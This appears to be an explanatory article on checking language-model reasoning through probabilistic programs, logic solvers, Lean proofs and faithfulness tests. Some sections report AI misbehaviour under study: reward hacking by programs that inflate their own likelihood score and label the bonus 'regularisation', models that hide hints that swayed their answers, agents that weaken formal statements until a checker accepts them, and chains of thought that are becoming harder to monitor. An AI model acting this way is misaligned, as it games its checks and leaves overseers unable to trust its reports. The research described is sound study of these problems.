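Languages for such programs predate today's language models. In 2007 Luc De Raedt, Angelika Kimmig and Hannu Toivonen introduced ProbLog, which attaches probabilities to the facts in a logic program. If A links to B with probability 0.9, B links to C with probability 0.8, and a rule says that links can be chained, then A reaches C with probability 0.72. Adding a direct link from A to C with probability 0.5 raises this to 0.86, because ProbLog does not double-count the cases where both routes exist. *Church* (2012), first published in 2008, presents a more general language that adds random choices and observations to the programming language Scheme.

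People had to write these programs by hand until language models could write code. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's Codex to translate English sentences into Church. Its first example is a hand-written model of a tug-of-war tournament, in which each player has a fixed strength and a tendency to be lazy in some matches. Codex translated statements about results into observations and questions into queries, and Church simulated 1,000 tournaments that fit the observations. After Josh had won three matches, the estimated chance that a newcomer, Gabe, would beat him was 24%. A win by Gabe then raised the estimate of his strength more if the user had described Josh as rarely lazy.

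The examples illustrate the approach but do not measure its accuracy. They also show how much the translator decides. Codex turned "pretty strong" into a strength above 60 and "real slackers" into a laziness above 0.9. Wong and colleagues call its threshold for another such phrase arbitrary. Translating vague words into formal logic raises the same difficulty.

In a later system, the language model writes the whole program. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, had Llama 3.1 70B list the relevant variables, work out how they depend on each other, and write the code. On questions about three sports, the programs' answers matched the human participants' average judgments about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half, and better than the same language model's answers did without a program.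 However, agreement with people does not establish accuracy. The system also accepted the first program that ran.

Such programs can also supply training data. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model's answer probabilities to match the posteriors from programs that a language model wrote. This resembles the Bayesian teaching of Qiu and colleagues. The trained model then answers without a program that a reader could inspect.

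### Averaging over many programs

A language model can write many different programs for the same question. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, therefore generates a large number and averages their posteriors, giving more weight to programs that made the observed data more probable. If $t$ is the user's description, $x$ the data, $z$ the unknown and $m_1, \dots, m_N$ the programs, then

$$P(z \mid x, t) \approx \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\, P(z \mid x, m_n), \qquad w_n = \frac{P(x \mid m_n)}{\sum_k P(x \mid m_k)}.$$

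One of Domke's test problems is a coin that landed heads 14 times in 20 flips. Suppose there are only two programs, one that assumes a fair coin and one that treats every bias as equally likely. The observed sequence is about 1.3 times as probable under the unknown-bias program, which therefore gets 56% of the weight. The fair-coin program gives a 50% chance of heads on the next flip and the unknown-bias program gives 68%, so their weighted average is 60%.

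Domke invented new problems so that the language model could not have memorized the answers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 1,024 programs for most of them:

| Problem | Programs that ran | Effect of weighting by fit |
|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | 960 of 1,024 | 79% chance of rain, against 57% with equal weights |
| Bias of a coin, three descriptions | 848 to 989 of 1,024 | Answers reflected what the user said about the coin |
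| A candidate's popularity | 568 of 1,024 | Little obvious benefit |
| City temperatures | 736 of 1,024 | No obvious benefit |
| Gold in a rod, 150 measurements | 71 of 16,384 | Clearly better than equal weights |

In the rain problem, 8 of 22 days were wet, but neighboring days usually had the same weather and the last three were wet. Programs that treated the days as independent gave about a 36% chance of rain, and programs that linked each day to the one before gave about 67%. One program that linked several days had most of the weight in the average. There are too few problems here to show whether the method is calibrated.

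Most of the weight often ends up on one program because small differences in fit compound with each data point. With 140 heads in 200 flips, the unknown-bias program would be about a million times as probable as the fair-coin program. Concentrating the weight this way is reasonable if one of the programs is right. If all are wrong, the average mostly reflects the least wrong one and hides the disagreement among the others.

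*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Domke co-wrote, tested this on county-level losses from wildfires, floods and hurricanes. Domke's original weighting put at least 99.8% of the weight on a single program in each of the three tasks. Stacking instead chooses the weights that give the best predictions of each data point from the others. It spread the weight over two or three programs but predicted new counties no better.

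The weights also depend on how the language model writes its code. Computing the exact probability of the data is usually too hard, so Domke uses an estimate that tends to be too low. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (Xu, 2026) shows that this estimate can be much lower for one version of a program than for an equivalent one. For example, a program about coaching in eight schools can draw each school's effect directly from a bell curve, or draw a number from a standard bell curve and then scale and shift it. These are mathematically the same model, but Domke's procedure gave one version 1.9 times the weight of the other. In a problem with 64 groups, the ratio was 8.9.

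Among the programs that Xu could classify, GPT-4o mini always drew the effects directly and Claude Opus 5 never did. The weight of a hypothesis can therefore depend on which language model wrote it as a program. To correct for this, Xu generates alternative versions of each program, checks that they are equivalent, and uses the highest estimate. The problem extends to other methods that rank programs by estimated fit, such as ModelSMC, which Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026) use in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* to propose, refine and weight scientific models.

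*Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (Garg, Israel and colleagues, 2026) uses probabilistic programs for a different purpose: to sample variants of a program without running the language model again. The model writes ordinary Python, and software turns some of the code's digits and operators into random variables, using the probabilities the model gave to the alternatives. For example, a model asked to add the smallest positive even number and the smallest prime might write `0 + 2`. Resampling the `0` can produce the correct `2 + 2`.

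They tested this on school mathematics, on predicting inputs to short programs, and on code for drawing charts. With a verifier scoring all the candidates, adding five variants of each program raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 82.7% to 84.8%. The probabilities describe what the model might have written, so they do not give a posterior for a fact about the world. The tests did not measure calibration.

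### Programs that run but are statistically wrong

Suppose a shop received 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 9, 0, 0, 8 and 2 complaints on ten successive days, and its owner wants to know the chance of eight or more tomorrow. A language model might write a program that uses the Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts, which assumes that complaints arrive independently at a steady rate. With the average of two a day, the program runs without errors and gives 0.1%, even though the shop received eight or more complaints on two of the ten days. The calculation is correct, but the Poisson model is misspecified, meaning that its assumptions don't fit the process that produced the data.

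A posterior predictive check can reveal this. The engine fits the program, simulates many new datasets from it, and compares them with the real one. The real data have at least six days without complaints, which happens in fewer than one in a thousand datasets simulated at an average of two complaints a day. So the program needs a distribution that allows for quiet days and sudden bursts.

Simulation-based calibration tests whether the engine recovers answers the tester knows. For a coin program, the tester draws a bias from the program's own prior, simulates some flips, and has the engine draw nine values from the posterior. The tester counts how many of the nine are below the true bias. Over 1,000 repetitions, each count from 0 to 9 should occur about 100 times. Too many 0s and 9s mean the posteriors are too narrow. The test never uses the real data, so the complaints program could pass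 it.

To measure how well such checks work, Xu, Zeng and colleagues built 200 pairs of correct and wrong programs covering 14 kinds of misspecification (*Calibration, Not Compilation*, 2026). The misspecifications included using a bell curve for data with extreme values, leaving out variables, ignoring links between successive measurements, and choosing priors that exclude the true value. All the wrong programs passed unit tests, which checked only that a program ran and returned finite numbers in the right format.

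| Checks | Wrong programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration | 5% | 5% |
| Signs of trouble in the engine's sampling | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks | 56% | 0% |
| All three statistical checks | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus comparison with standard models | 78% | 2% |
| Predictive and sampling checks, plus comparison with the correct program | 88% | 2% |

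The comparisons in the last two rows use predictions of new data. The 88% is an upper bound because it assumes access to the correct program, and anyone who had that wouldn't need the check. In real use, the relevant range is 62% to 78%.

The researchers also had nine language models write 45 programs each from scratch, using neutral descriptions that did not hint at the right distribution. Of the programs that ran, between 15% (Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 6 of 40) and 47% (GPT-4o mini, about 17 of 36) were misspecified, judged by how well they predicted new data compared with a correct program. Unit tests caught none of them. The percentages are rough because the samples are small, and newer models may do better.

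Telling a model which feature of the data its program failed to reproduce helped it correct the mistake. With this feedback, seven of the more capable models repaired 84% of the misspecified programs, compared with 71% after a review by another language model and 46% when simply asked for a correction. When told that all unit tests had passed, they repaired only 36%, presumably because they treated this as evidence that the program was correct.

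Even the best checks miss errors that don't affect the statistics they measure. If two programs make the same predictions about the data but represent different causes, no predictive check can distinguish them. For example, a program might correctly predict that people who take a medicine are sicker than others, but wrongly represent the medicine as the cause of their illness. A person who knows the subject might spot that error in the code.

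### Programs that cheat on their score

Training a model to write programs that fit the data well creates another way to fail. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model's program assigned to the data. The data were three yes-or-no values, so a valid program's probabilities for the eight possible datasets must add up to 1.

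By the fifth training step, some programs broke this rule by counting the same data twice or adding a bonus to their own score. A few earned rewards that implied a "probability" above 1,000. The bonus was sometimes labelled as a legitimate statistical technique, such as "regularisation", so a reader skimming the code might miss the problem. Such programs were still a small minority when training ended.

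Karwowski and colleagues prove that this kind of cheating is prevented by a restricted language in which a program must observe each data point exactly once and cannot make arbitrary changes to the score. Their practical checker for PyMC, a widely used probabilistic language, rejected all 20 examples of cheating they tried. The restrictions also exclude some legitimate programs. In a collection of 1,163 existing models, 62% met the rules of a similar checker with at most minor changes.

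### When the calculation is too hard

Even a correct program may take too long to run. Each yes-or-no unknown doubles the number of possible combinations, so 50 unknowns have more than a quadrillion. Engines can often, but not always, use the program's structure to avoid checking every combination. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard in general. A method that was fast in every case could also be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

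A logic puzzle shows why. A program can flip a coin to make each statement in the puzzle true or false, then return whether the result satisfies all the clues. The probability that it does is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so calculating that probability settles whether a solution exists. An estimate guaranteed to be within, say, a factor of two of the true probability would also settle the question, because the estimate could be zero only if the true probability were zero. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation with guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard in general.

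These results concern the worst cases, and small programs like the pharmacy one take almost no time. But discarding runs quickly becomes slow as observations are added. If a program has 20 independent observations, each with a 50% chance of matching, only about one run in a million is kept. Wong, Collins and colleagues used this method and halved the number of samples in their most complex experiment to save time.

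Domke's system and the one in *Calibration, Not Compilation* use a faster sampler that moves step by step through the plausible values. It usually works well, but it can miss whole regions and may give no warning when it does. Xu and colleagues left mixture models, which divide data into hidden groups, out of their main results because the sampler failed even on the correct program. Their checks would have flagged that program as wrong because of the sampler's failure.

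## Translating an answer into logic that a machine can check

Many questions, such as whether an employee may carry over leave, depend on definite rules. A language model can translate the rules, the facts and a proposed answer into formal logic, and a separate program, such as a solver or proof checker, can then check whether the answer follows from the rules and facts. This program very rarely makes a mistake. Errors are more likely to come from the translation, just as a probabilistic program can calculate correctly from assumptions that don't fit the data.

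### Proved, refuted or undetermined

Suppose a staff handbook says "staff may carry over leave if the manager approves". Ana's manager has not approved, and a chatbot tells Ana she can't carry over her leave. Let $A$ stand for "the manager approves" and $C$ for "Ana may carry over leave". A language model might write the rule as $A \rightarrow C$ (if $A$, then $C$), the fact as $\neg A$ (not $A$), and the chatbot's claim as $\neg C$.

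The solver runs two searches. It first looks for a situation in which the premises are true and the claim is false. If there is none, it has proved the claim. It then looks for a situation in which the premises and the claim are all true. If there is none, it has refuted the claim. If both kinds of situation exist, the premises leave the claim undetermined. If neither exists, the premises contradict each other. Contradictory premises imply every claim, so a system that skipped the second search would accept anything the chatbot wrote as proved whenever the premises conflicted.

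In Ana's case both kinds exist, so the claim is undetermined. The company may have no other way to carry over leave, or another rule, perhaps one on parental leave, may allow it without approval. But many readers would take the handbook to mean that approval is also required, which is $A \leftrightarrow C$ ($A$ if and only if $C$), and under that reading the solver proves the chatbot's claim.

| Rule as translated | Manager has approved | Manager has not approved | Premises don't mention approval |
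|---|---|---|---|
| "If": $A \rightarrow C$ | Ana may carry over leave | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| "If and only if": $A \leftrightarrow C$ | Ana may carry over leave | Ana may not | Undetermined |

The solver is right in all six cases because it checks the formula, not the handbook. The last column also depends on how the translator treats a missing approval. If Ana's file contains no approval, the translator has to decide whether to add $\neg A$ or leave $A$ undetermined, since the manager may have approved without recording it.

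A solver can always settle a problem as small as this one. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always settle statements about "every" or "some" member of an unlimited collection, so for those a solver may also stop without an answer.

### From logic puzzles to company policies

Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, established this division of labor between the language model and the solver, mainly on logic puzzles. Logic-LM passes the solver's error messages back to the language model, which uses them to correct its translation. LINC translates each problem several times and takes the majority verdict.

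Later systems check a model's own reasoning. *FoVer*, by Pei, Du and Jin, translates a written argument into first-order logic, which can express "every" and "some", and checks it with the solver Z3. *VeryTrace* (2026) turns each reasoning step into an explicit claim, checks some claims with a program and has a language model audit others. *interwhen* (2026) checks reasoning against a policy while the model is still writing. A language model writes its checking programs in advance in the proof language Lean, along with proofs that each program matches its specification.

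The best-documented commercial system, Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, compares a chatbot's answers with a company's policy. An, Bayless and colleagues describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model first translates the policy document into rules, which the company's experts can test and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. If the translations agree, a solver compares them with the rules. The solver returns the rules that prove or refute the answer. If the rules do neither, it returns one scenario in which the answer is true and one in which it is false.

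In one example, a senior with \$35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot replies that this is not enough. The low-season fee is \$37.50. With the 40% senior discount, a \$10 processing fee and 10% tax, the visit costs \$35.75. Visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents on the dollar and use them for up to half the fee, but the discount then falls to 25%. The solver found that \$15 of credits lowers the total to \$35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both accepted the chatbot's answer.

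The solver's result depends on what the policy means by "the final expense", the amount it taxes. The translation applies the tax to what the visitor actually pays, which a reader can find out only because the rules are written down. If the tax applies to the full fee, including the part covered by credits, the cheapest visit costs \$35.75 and the chatbot was right.

### What "99% accuracy" measures

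AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99%. In An and colleagues' tests, the figure above 99% is what they call soundness, the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a program that approved nothing would score 100%.

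They tested the system three times on each of 563 answers to questions about policy documents, without anyone correcting the rules. Two thirds of the answers were correct. The table includes Logic-LM and LINC, which they adapted to the task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which read the document and judged the answer directly after extended reasoning.

| System | Wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions | Soundness | Approvals that were right | Correct answers approved |
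|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| Logic-LM | 33 | 98.0% | 86.4% | 18.6% |
| LINC | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |

Automated Reasoning checks wrongly approved few answers partly because it approved few answers overall. Its overall accuracy was 42%, while approving every answer would have scored 67%. An and colleagues chose soundness because companies that run chatbots want to know how often any given request will receive a wrong approval. A user who sees an approved answer instead needs to know how likely it is to be correct, which the fourth column shows. On that measure, the difference between Amazon's system and Claude is small enough to be chance. Claude also approved nearly four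 times as many correct answers. Amazon's system has a clearer advantage in that a person can check the rules and scenarios behind its verdict.

Correcting the rules by hand seems to help. The automatic translation of Ryanair's refund policy contained one rule that denied a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and another that granted a refund to anyone denied boarding. The rules contradicted each other when a passenger was denied boarding on a flight that operated, and the solver flagged both. The second was meant as an exception to the first. After several hours of such corrections, the system approved 20 of 44 correct answers instead of 11, and its wrong approvals fell from two to none. The test had only 62 cases, and the people correcting the rules had seen about two thirds of them.

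The system can also check only what the rules can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to submit homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the system may find the claim valid.

### How often translations change the meaning

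Textbook mathematics is well suited to translation because its language is precise. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had several systems translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. Lean can confirm that a translation is well formed, but it can't compare the translation with the English. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search and see Lean's error messages, produced 198 well-formed translations. Human reviewers found that at least 54 of them (27%) differed in meaning from the original.

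Lean's error messages greatly increased the number of well-formed translations, but nearly half of the extra ones failed the test of whether they kept the original meaning. An agent that has to satisfy the checker can drop a condition or weaken the conclusion until the error disappears.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the same statements in a single attempt. The automatic judges rejected 54 of the well-formed results, but a closer review found real errors in only four, about 1% of all 454 translations. Opus 5.5 did part of that review, so it was partly judging its own work. The accepted translations may also contain errors, although when human reviewers checked accepted translations from earlier systems, they confirmed about 96% of them.

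Better models cannot remove ambiguity from the original text. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites audits in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate translation into logic. For example, "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or that they all read the same one. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates requirements about the order of events, removed 48% of the data in existing benchmarks after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. Part of any measured error rate may therefore come from disputable reference answers rather than wrong translations.

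Clark and Katz use a hand-built grammar of English to derive the possible readings of a sentence. Their system accepts a language model's formula only if a solver shows it is equivalent to one of these readings, and it abstains if it can't complete the search. When they used it to filter translations for logic problems, all the remaining answers were correct. The filter can also guide repairs. Telling the language model what was wrong raised its success rate from 4.8% to 22.8%, and showing it the nearest legitimate reading raised the rate to 62.6%.

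For Ana's rule, however, such a grammar would probably produce only the literal "if". The system would then certify $A \rightarrow C$ and reject $A \leftrightarrow C$, even if the company meant $A \leftrightarrow C$. Grammar can't determine what a rule's writer intended but left unsaid.

Ordinary testing can miss this kind of error. If every test case involves a manager who approved, both translations of the rule give the right verdict. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes work on a separate verifier that looks for wrong translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged.

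### Agreement among translations

Several systems translate a text more than once and treat agreement between the translations as a sign that they are right. In Automated Reasoning checks, the confidence in a translated claim is the share of translations that imply it. If two of three translations imply that Ana may not carry over leave, that claim has a confidence of 0.67. By default, the system gives no verdict unless all three agree. On the policy questions, requiring all three to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10 but also nearly halved the share of correct answers approved.

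Every approval under the strict setting had a translation confidence of 1.0, yet 5.6% of these approvals were wrong, so the confidence is not the probability that the verdict is right. Agreement about the answer can't reveal a mistake in the company rules, which the system translated earlier.

In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) examined what happens when translations disagree. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write several translations of each of 64 safety rules for Amazon's cloud services. For 44 rules, all the translations were logically equivalent. For the other 20, they compared the most common translation with an expert's. It matched in eight cases, was stricter than necessary in seven, and would have let a violation through in five.

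One of the rules required all "methods" (types of request) in a web service to have logging enabled. Four of the ten translations meant "if there are any methods, they must all have logging", and three meant "there must be methods, and they must all have logging". Choosing the most common translation would give the first version, which allows a service with no methods, but Amazon's rule was meant to forbid that.

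Acar and Goldweber arrange several translations of a rule into logic from strict to lenient. A solver calculates the exact difference between each translation and the next, and a language model judges whether the original rule permits it. For enforcement, the system chooses the most lenient translation that still guarantees the rule is met. Its choice was safe in all 20 cases. In a follow-up with 152 more statements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices. They may have missed others, because they inspected only the choices that Opus 4.6 flagged, and the same model had written the translations and judged the differences.

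The same calculation is useful even when nobody can choose between translations. For Ana's rule, "if and only if" is the strict version and "if" the lenient one. They differ in exactly one situation:

$$(A \rightarrow C) \wedge \neg(A \leftrightarrow C) \;=\; C \wedge \neg A$$

This is the situation in which Ana may carry over leave without approval. The system can therefore prompt the company to confirm whether that is ever allowed, which is more helpful than reporting that translations agreed 60% of the time.

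Another check requires only one translation of the original text. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translate a rule into logic, the formula back into English, and that English into logic again, then use a solver to compare the two formulas. They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. In a separate model's comparison of the English versions, rules that failed the solver's check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as those that passed.

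A translation can pass the comparison and still be unfaithful. If a model first turns Ana's rule into "if and only if", it may translate this back into words as "staff may carry over leave only with the manager's approval, which is sufficient". The second formula will then match the first, although neither matches the handbook's literal wording. Repeated translations can share a misreading for the same reason that repeated answers can share a misconception.

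### Proof when the statement is already formal

In mathematics, someone can write the statement in a formal language first and check it carefully, so that all later work concerns a fixed formula. Lean is a programming language for this purpose. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Here is the stricter version of Ana's case in Lean:

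```
theorem ana (A C : Prop) (rule : A ↔ C) (not_approved : ¬A) : ¬C :=
  fun c => not_approved (rule.mpr c)
```

The first line states the theorem that, given the rule and the lack of approval, Ana may not carry over leave. The second line proves it by showing that if $C$ were true, the rule would imply $A$, which contradicts the second premise. If someone replaces `↔` with `→`, Lean rejects the proof, and no other proof is possible.

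The same method works for statements in current mathematical research. In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that every smooth four-dimensional space with the topology of a sphere is smoothly equivalent to the standard sphere. Two spaces have the same topology if a continuous, reversible map connects them. They are smoothly equivalent if some such map is also smooth in both directions, with no kinks or infinite slopes. The model constructed a smooth space that has the topology of the four-dimensional sphere but is not smoothly equivalent to the standard one.

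GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof with its standard axioms and no missing steps. The Lean files run to 327,902 lines, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026). A reader who wants to know whether the conjecture is false needs to read only a tiny part of them, since the kernel has checked the rest. The reader still has to inspect three things.

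The first is the statement. Go Check Yourself found that the theorem negates a version of the conjecture adapted from Mathlib, Lean's main public library. The theorem establishes that at least one exotic sphere exists. OpenAI's six accompanying papers also argue for results outside the Lean theorem, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres. They give a second route to an exotic sphere too, which builds on work by the mathematician Kim Morrison. Morrison (2026) points out in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that this route does not yet have a Lean proof.

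A theorem can be formally valid and still be about the wrong thing if its definitions are wrong. For example, if someone defined "smoothly equivalent" to require that the map preserve all distances, an egg-shaped surface would count as different from a round one, and a "disproof" of the conjecture would be trivial. Using Mathlib's definitions makes such a mistake less likely because many other proofs depend on them. The reader needs to check only the definitions that the final statement uses, directly or through other definitions. A badly named or badly chosen definition inside the proof can make the argument hard to understand, but it can't make the final statement false, because the kernel would reject any step that didn't follow.

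Axioms are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. A dishonest or careless author could add the desired conclusion as an axiom and "prove" it in one line, or use the command `sorry`, which fills a gap without proving anything. Only three standard axioms are permitted in the Poincaré proof. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, one governs how Lean merges equivalent objects, and one allows a proof to select an object from any collection known not to be empty. Anyone can have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on.

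A proof of this kind makes an answer more checkable than any other method here can, although the model may have reached the answer by different steps.

### Uncertain premises

A valid proof guarantees its conclusion only if the premises are true. Mathematicians choose their axioms, but the premises of an everyday argument are claims about the world, and each may be wrong. If an argument has ten independent premises that are each 95% likely to be true, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten are true, but the solver still reports the conclusion as proved.

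If nobody knows how the premises depend on each other, the chance that all are true can fall within a wide range:

| Premises the proof uses, each 95% likely | All true if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 81% | 80% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 95% |

The lowest figure applies if no two premises ever fail together, and the highest applies if they always fail together. For ten facts copied from one database, the correct figure may be close to the highest, because the facts are likely to be wrong together.

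These figures are minimums for the conclusion, which may be true for some other reason even if a premise is false. A second proof from different premises can raise the minimum. If two independent proofs each have a 60% chance of resting only on true premises, the chance that at least one does is 84%. Many solvers can list the premises a proof used, so a reader can leave the others out of the calculation. A proof that needs only four of the ten has an 81% chance of resting only on true premises.

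Doubt about the translation enters the calculation in the same way. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Ana's company meant "if and only if" and, independently, a 5% chance that her manager approved without recording it. The rule then forbids carry-over with probability $0.7 \times 0.95$, or 66.5%, permits it with probability 5%, and does neither in the remaining 28.5% of cases. The chance that Ana may carry over her leave is therefore between 5% and 33.5%, depending on the company's other rules. Someone still has to estimate the 70% and the 5%, and those estimates can be as badly calibrated as any others.

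### Probabilities for statements nobody has proved

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about what can be proved. A coherent set of probabilities must give every provable statement a probability of 1, even if the shortest proof is millions of lines long. By this standard, a mathematician who gave the smooth Poincaré conjecture a 50% chance in 2025 was incoherent because it was already provably false, even though 50% may have been a reasonable estimate.

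*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a standard for such cases. It describes an imaginary market that sells a contract on every mathematical statement. Each contract pays 1 if its statement is true, so its price acts as a probability. Each day, a separate process supplies newly proved statements, and the prices adjust.

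Under the Dutch book argument, prices must give no bettor a guaranteed profit, which nobody can achieve without already knowing every theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues set a weaker requirement. They call a market a logical inductor if it cannot be exploited by any trading strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably fast. A strategy exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, judged by the outcomes that the proofs so far have not ruled out.

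Suppose the market prices the statement "this digit of pi is 7" at 0.30 for one far-off digit after another. If these digits look random to any fast program, about one in ten will be a 7. A trader who keeps selling small contracts at 0.30 will earn an average of about 0.20 on each as the digits become known, and can wait for earlier bets to settle before making new ones. No trader can keep profiting this way forever against a logical inductor, so the inductor's price must approach 0.10.

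Garrabrant and colleagues prove that many other desirable properties follow from this one condition. The price of every statement settles down over time, and the limiting prices are coherent. Statements that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove end up strictly between 0 and 1. The market also learns to recognize patterns among theorems before it has seen their proofs. If a fast program generates an endless list of provable statements $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$, the price $P_n$ on day $n$ satisfies

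$$P_n(\varphi_n) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty,$$

even if proving $\varphi_n$ takes far longer than $n$ days.

They also give an algorithm that meets the condition. It simulates more and more trading strategies, limits how much each can lose, and sets prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit in any possible outcome. The algorithm is much too slow for practical use. Its guarantees also concern the long run, and a logical inductor may give absurd prices for any finite number of days, so the theory can't show that the 70% probability a language model gives to a conjecture today is sound.

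A developer could test a model's probabilities the way researchers test forecasts, by recording them for many formal statements and scoring them once Lean has accepted a proof or a disproof. The scores would cover only the statements that someone had settled, which are probably easier than the rest.

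## Whether the reasoning shown is what produced the answer

Lean can confirm a proof no matter how the model found it. But most answers come with ordinary written reasoning, and a reader who relies on it assumes that it is faithful to how the model reached the answer. Researchers test this by changing the question, the written reasoning or the model's internal activity, and seeing whether the answer and the explanation respond as they should. They can't check it by comparing the text with the model's internal calculation, because that consists of billions of arithmetic operations.

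### Does the model admit to using a hint?

In the most common test, a researcher asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to one option, such as a remark that a professor favors B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning would mention it. The test measures how often the model's reasoning mentions the hint after such a switch.

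Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, most of them newer. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six kinds. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs that included one. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did. Across all models, the acknowledgment rate was 53.9% for hints that invited sycophancy and 35.5% for hints that appealed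 to consistency.

These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A small difference between two models therefore means little, although the gap between 40% and 90% is too large to be explained by the classification method. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. But a final answer is often too short to mention a hint, and a keyword search counts reasoning that mentions a hint only to dismiss it. The 28.6% figure is the relevant one for a user who sees only the final answer.

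Models may also acknowledge some kinds of hints and leave out others. Young cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Even when a model reports a hint, the test cannot show that the rest of its explanation is faithful.

### Changing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes

A second group of tests checks whether the written steps affect the answer. In the triangle problem, a researcher could change "the third side is 13 cm" to "14 cm" and let the model continue. If the model then gives a perimeter of 31 cm, its answer depends on that line. If it still gives 30 cm, it either corrected the error without saying so or never relied on the line.

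A researcher can also cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer. If the model gives its usual answer after half the steps, the answer didn't depend on the other half. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tried both kinds of change on earlier Claude models and, according to Young, found that answers depended on the written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

Such variation makes sense because a model that can solve an easy problem without writing anything may produce steps that don't affect its answer, while on a hard problem it may need the steps to store intermediate results. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of how a model reached an answer when the model couldn't have reached it without writing. Even then, testing a step by editing it may put the model in a situation that would never arise naturally. Du and colleagues avoid this by restarting the model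 before and after a step it wrote, but their method requires many runs for every step.

Newer models seem to depend less on written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. These findings suggest that the written reasoning of the strongest models may leave out more of what produced the answer, though they are not hint-test rates and can't be compared with Young's.

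### Genuine quotations that don't support the answer

A genuine quotation from a source can still fail to establish the answer, even though quotations look safer than free-form reasoning because a reader can look them up. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, measured how often this happens. Four language models read the public records of 16 invented companies and answered 128 questions about each, such as whether the company was preparing to raise money. The models had to cite exact quotations and were told to write "undetermined" if the evidence was insufficient.

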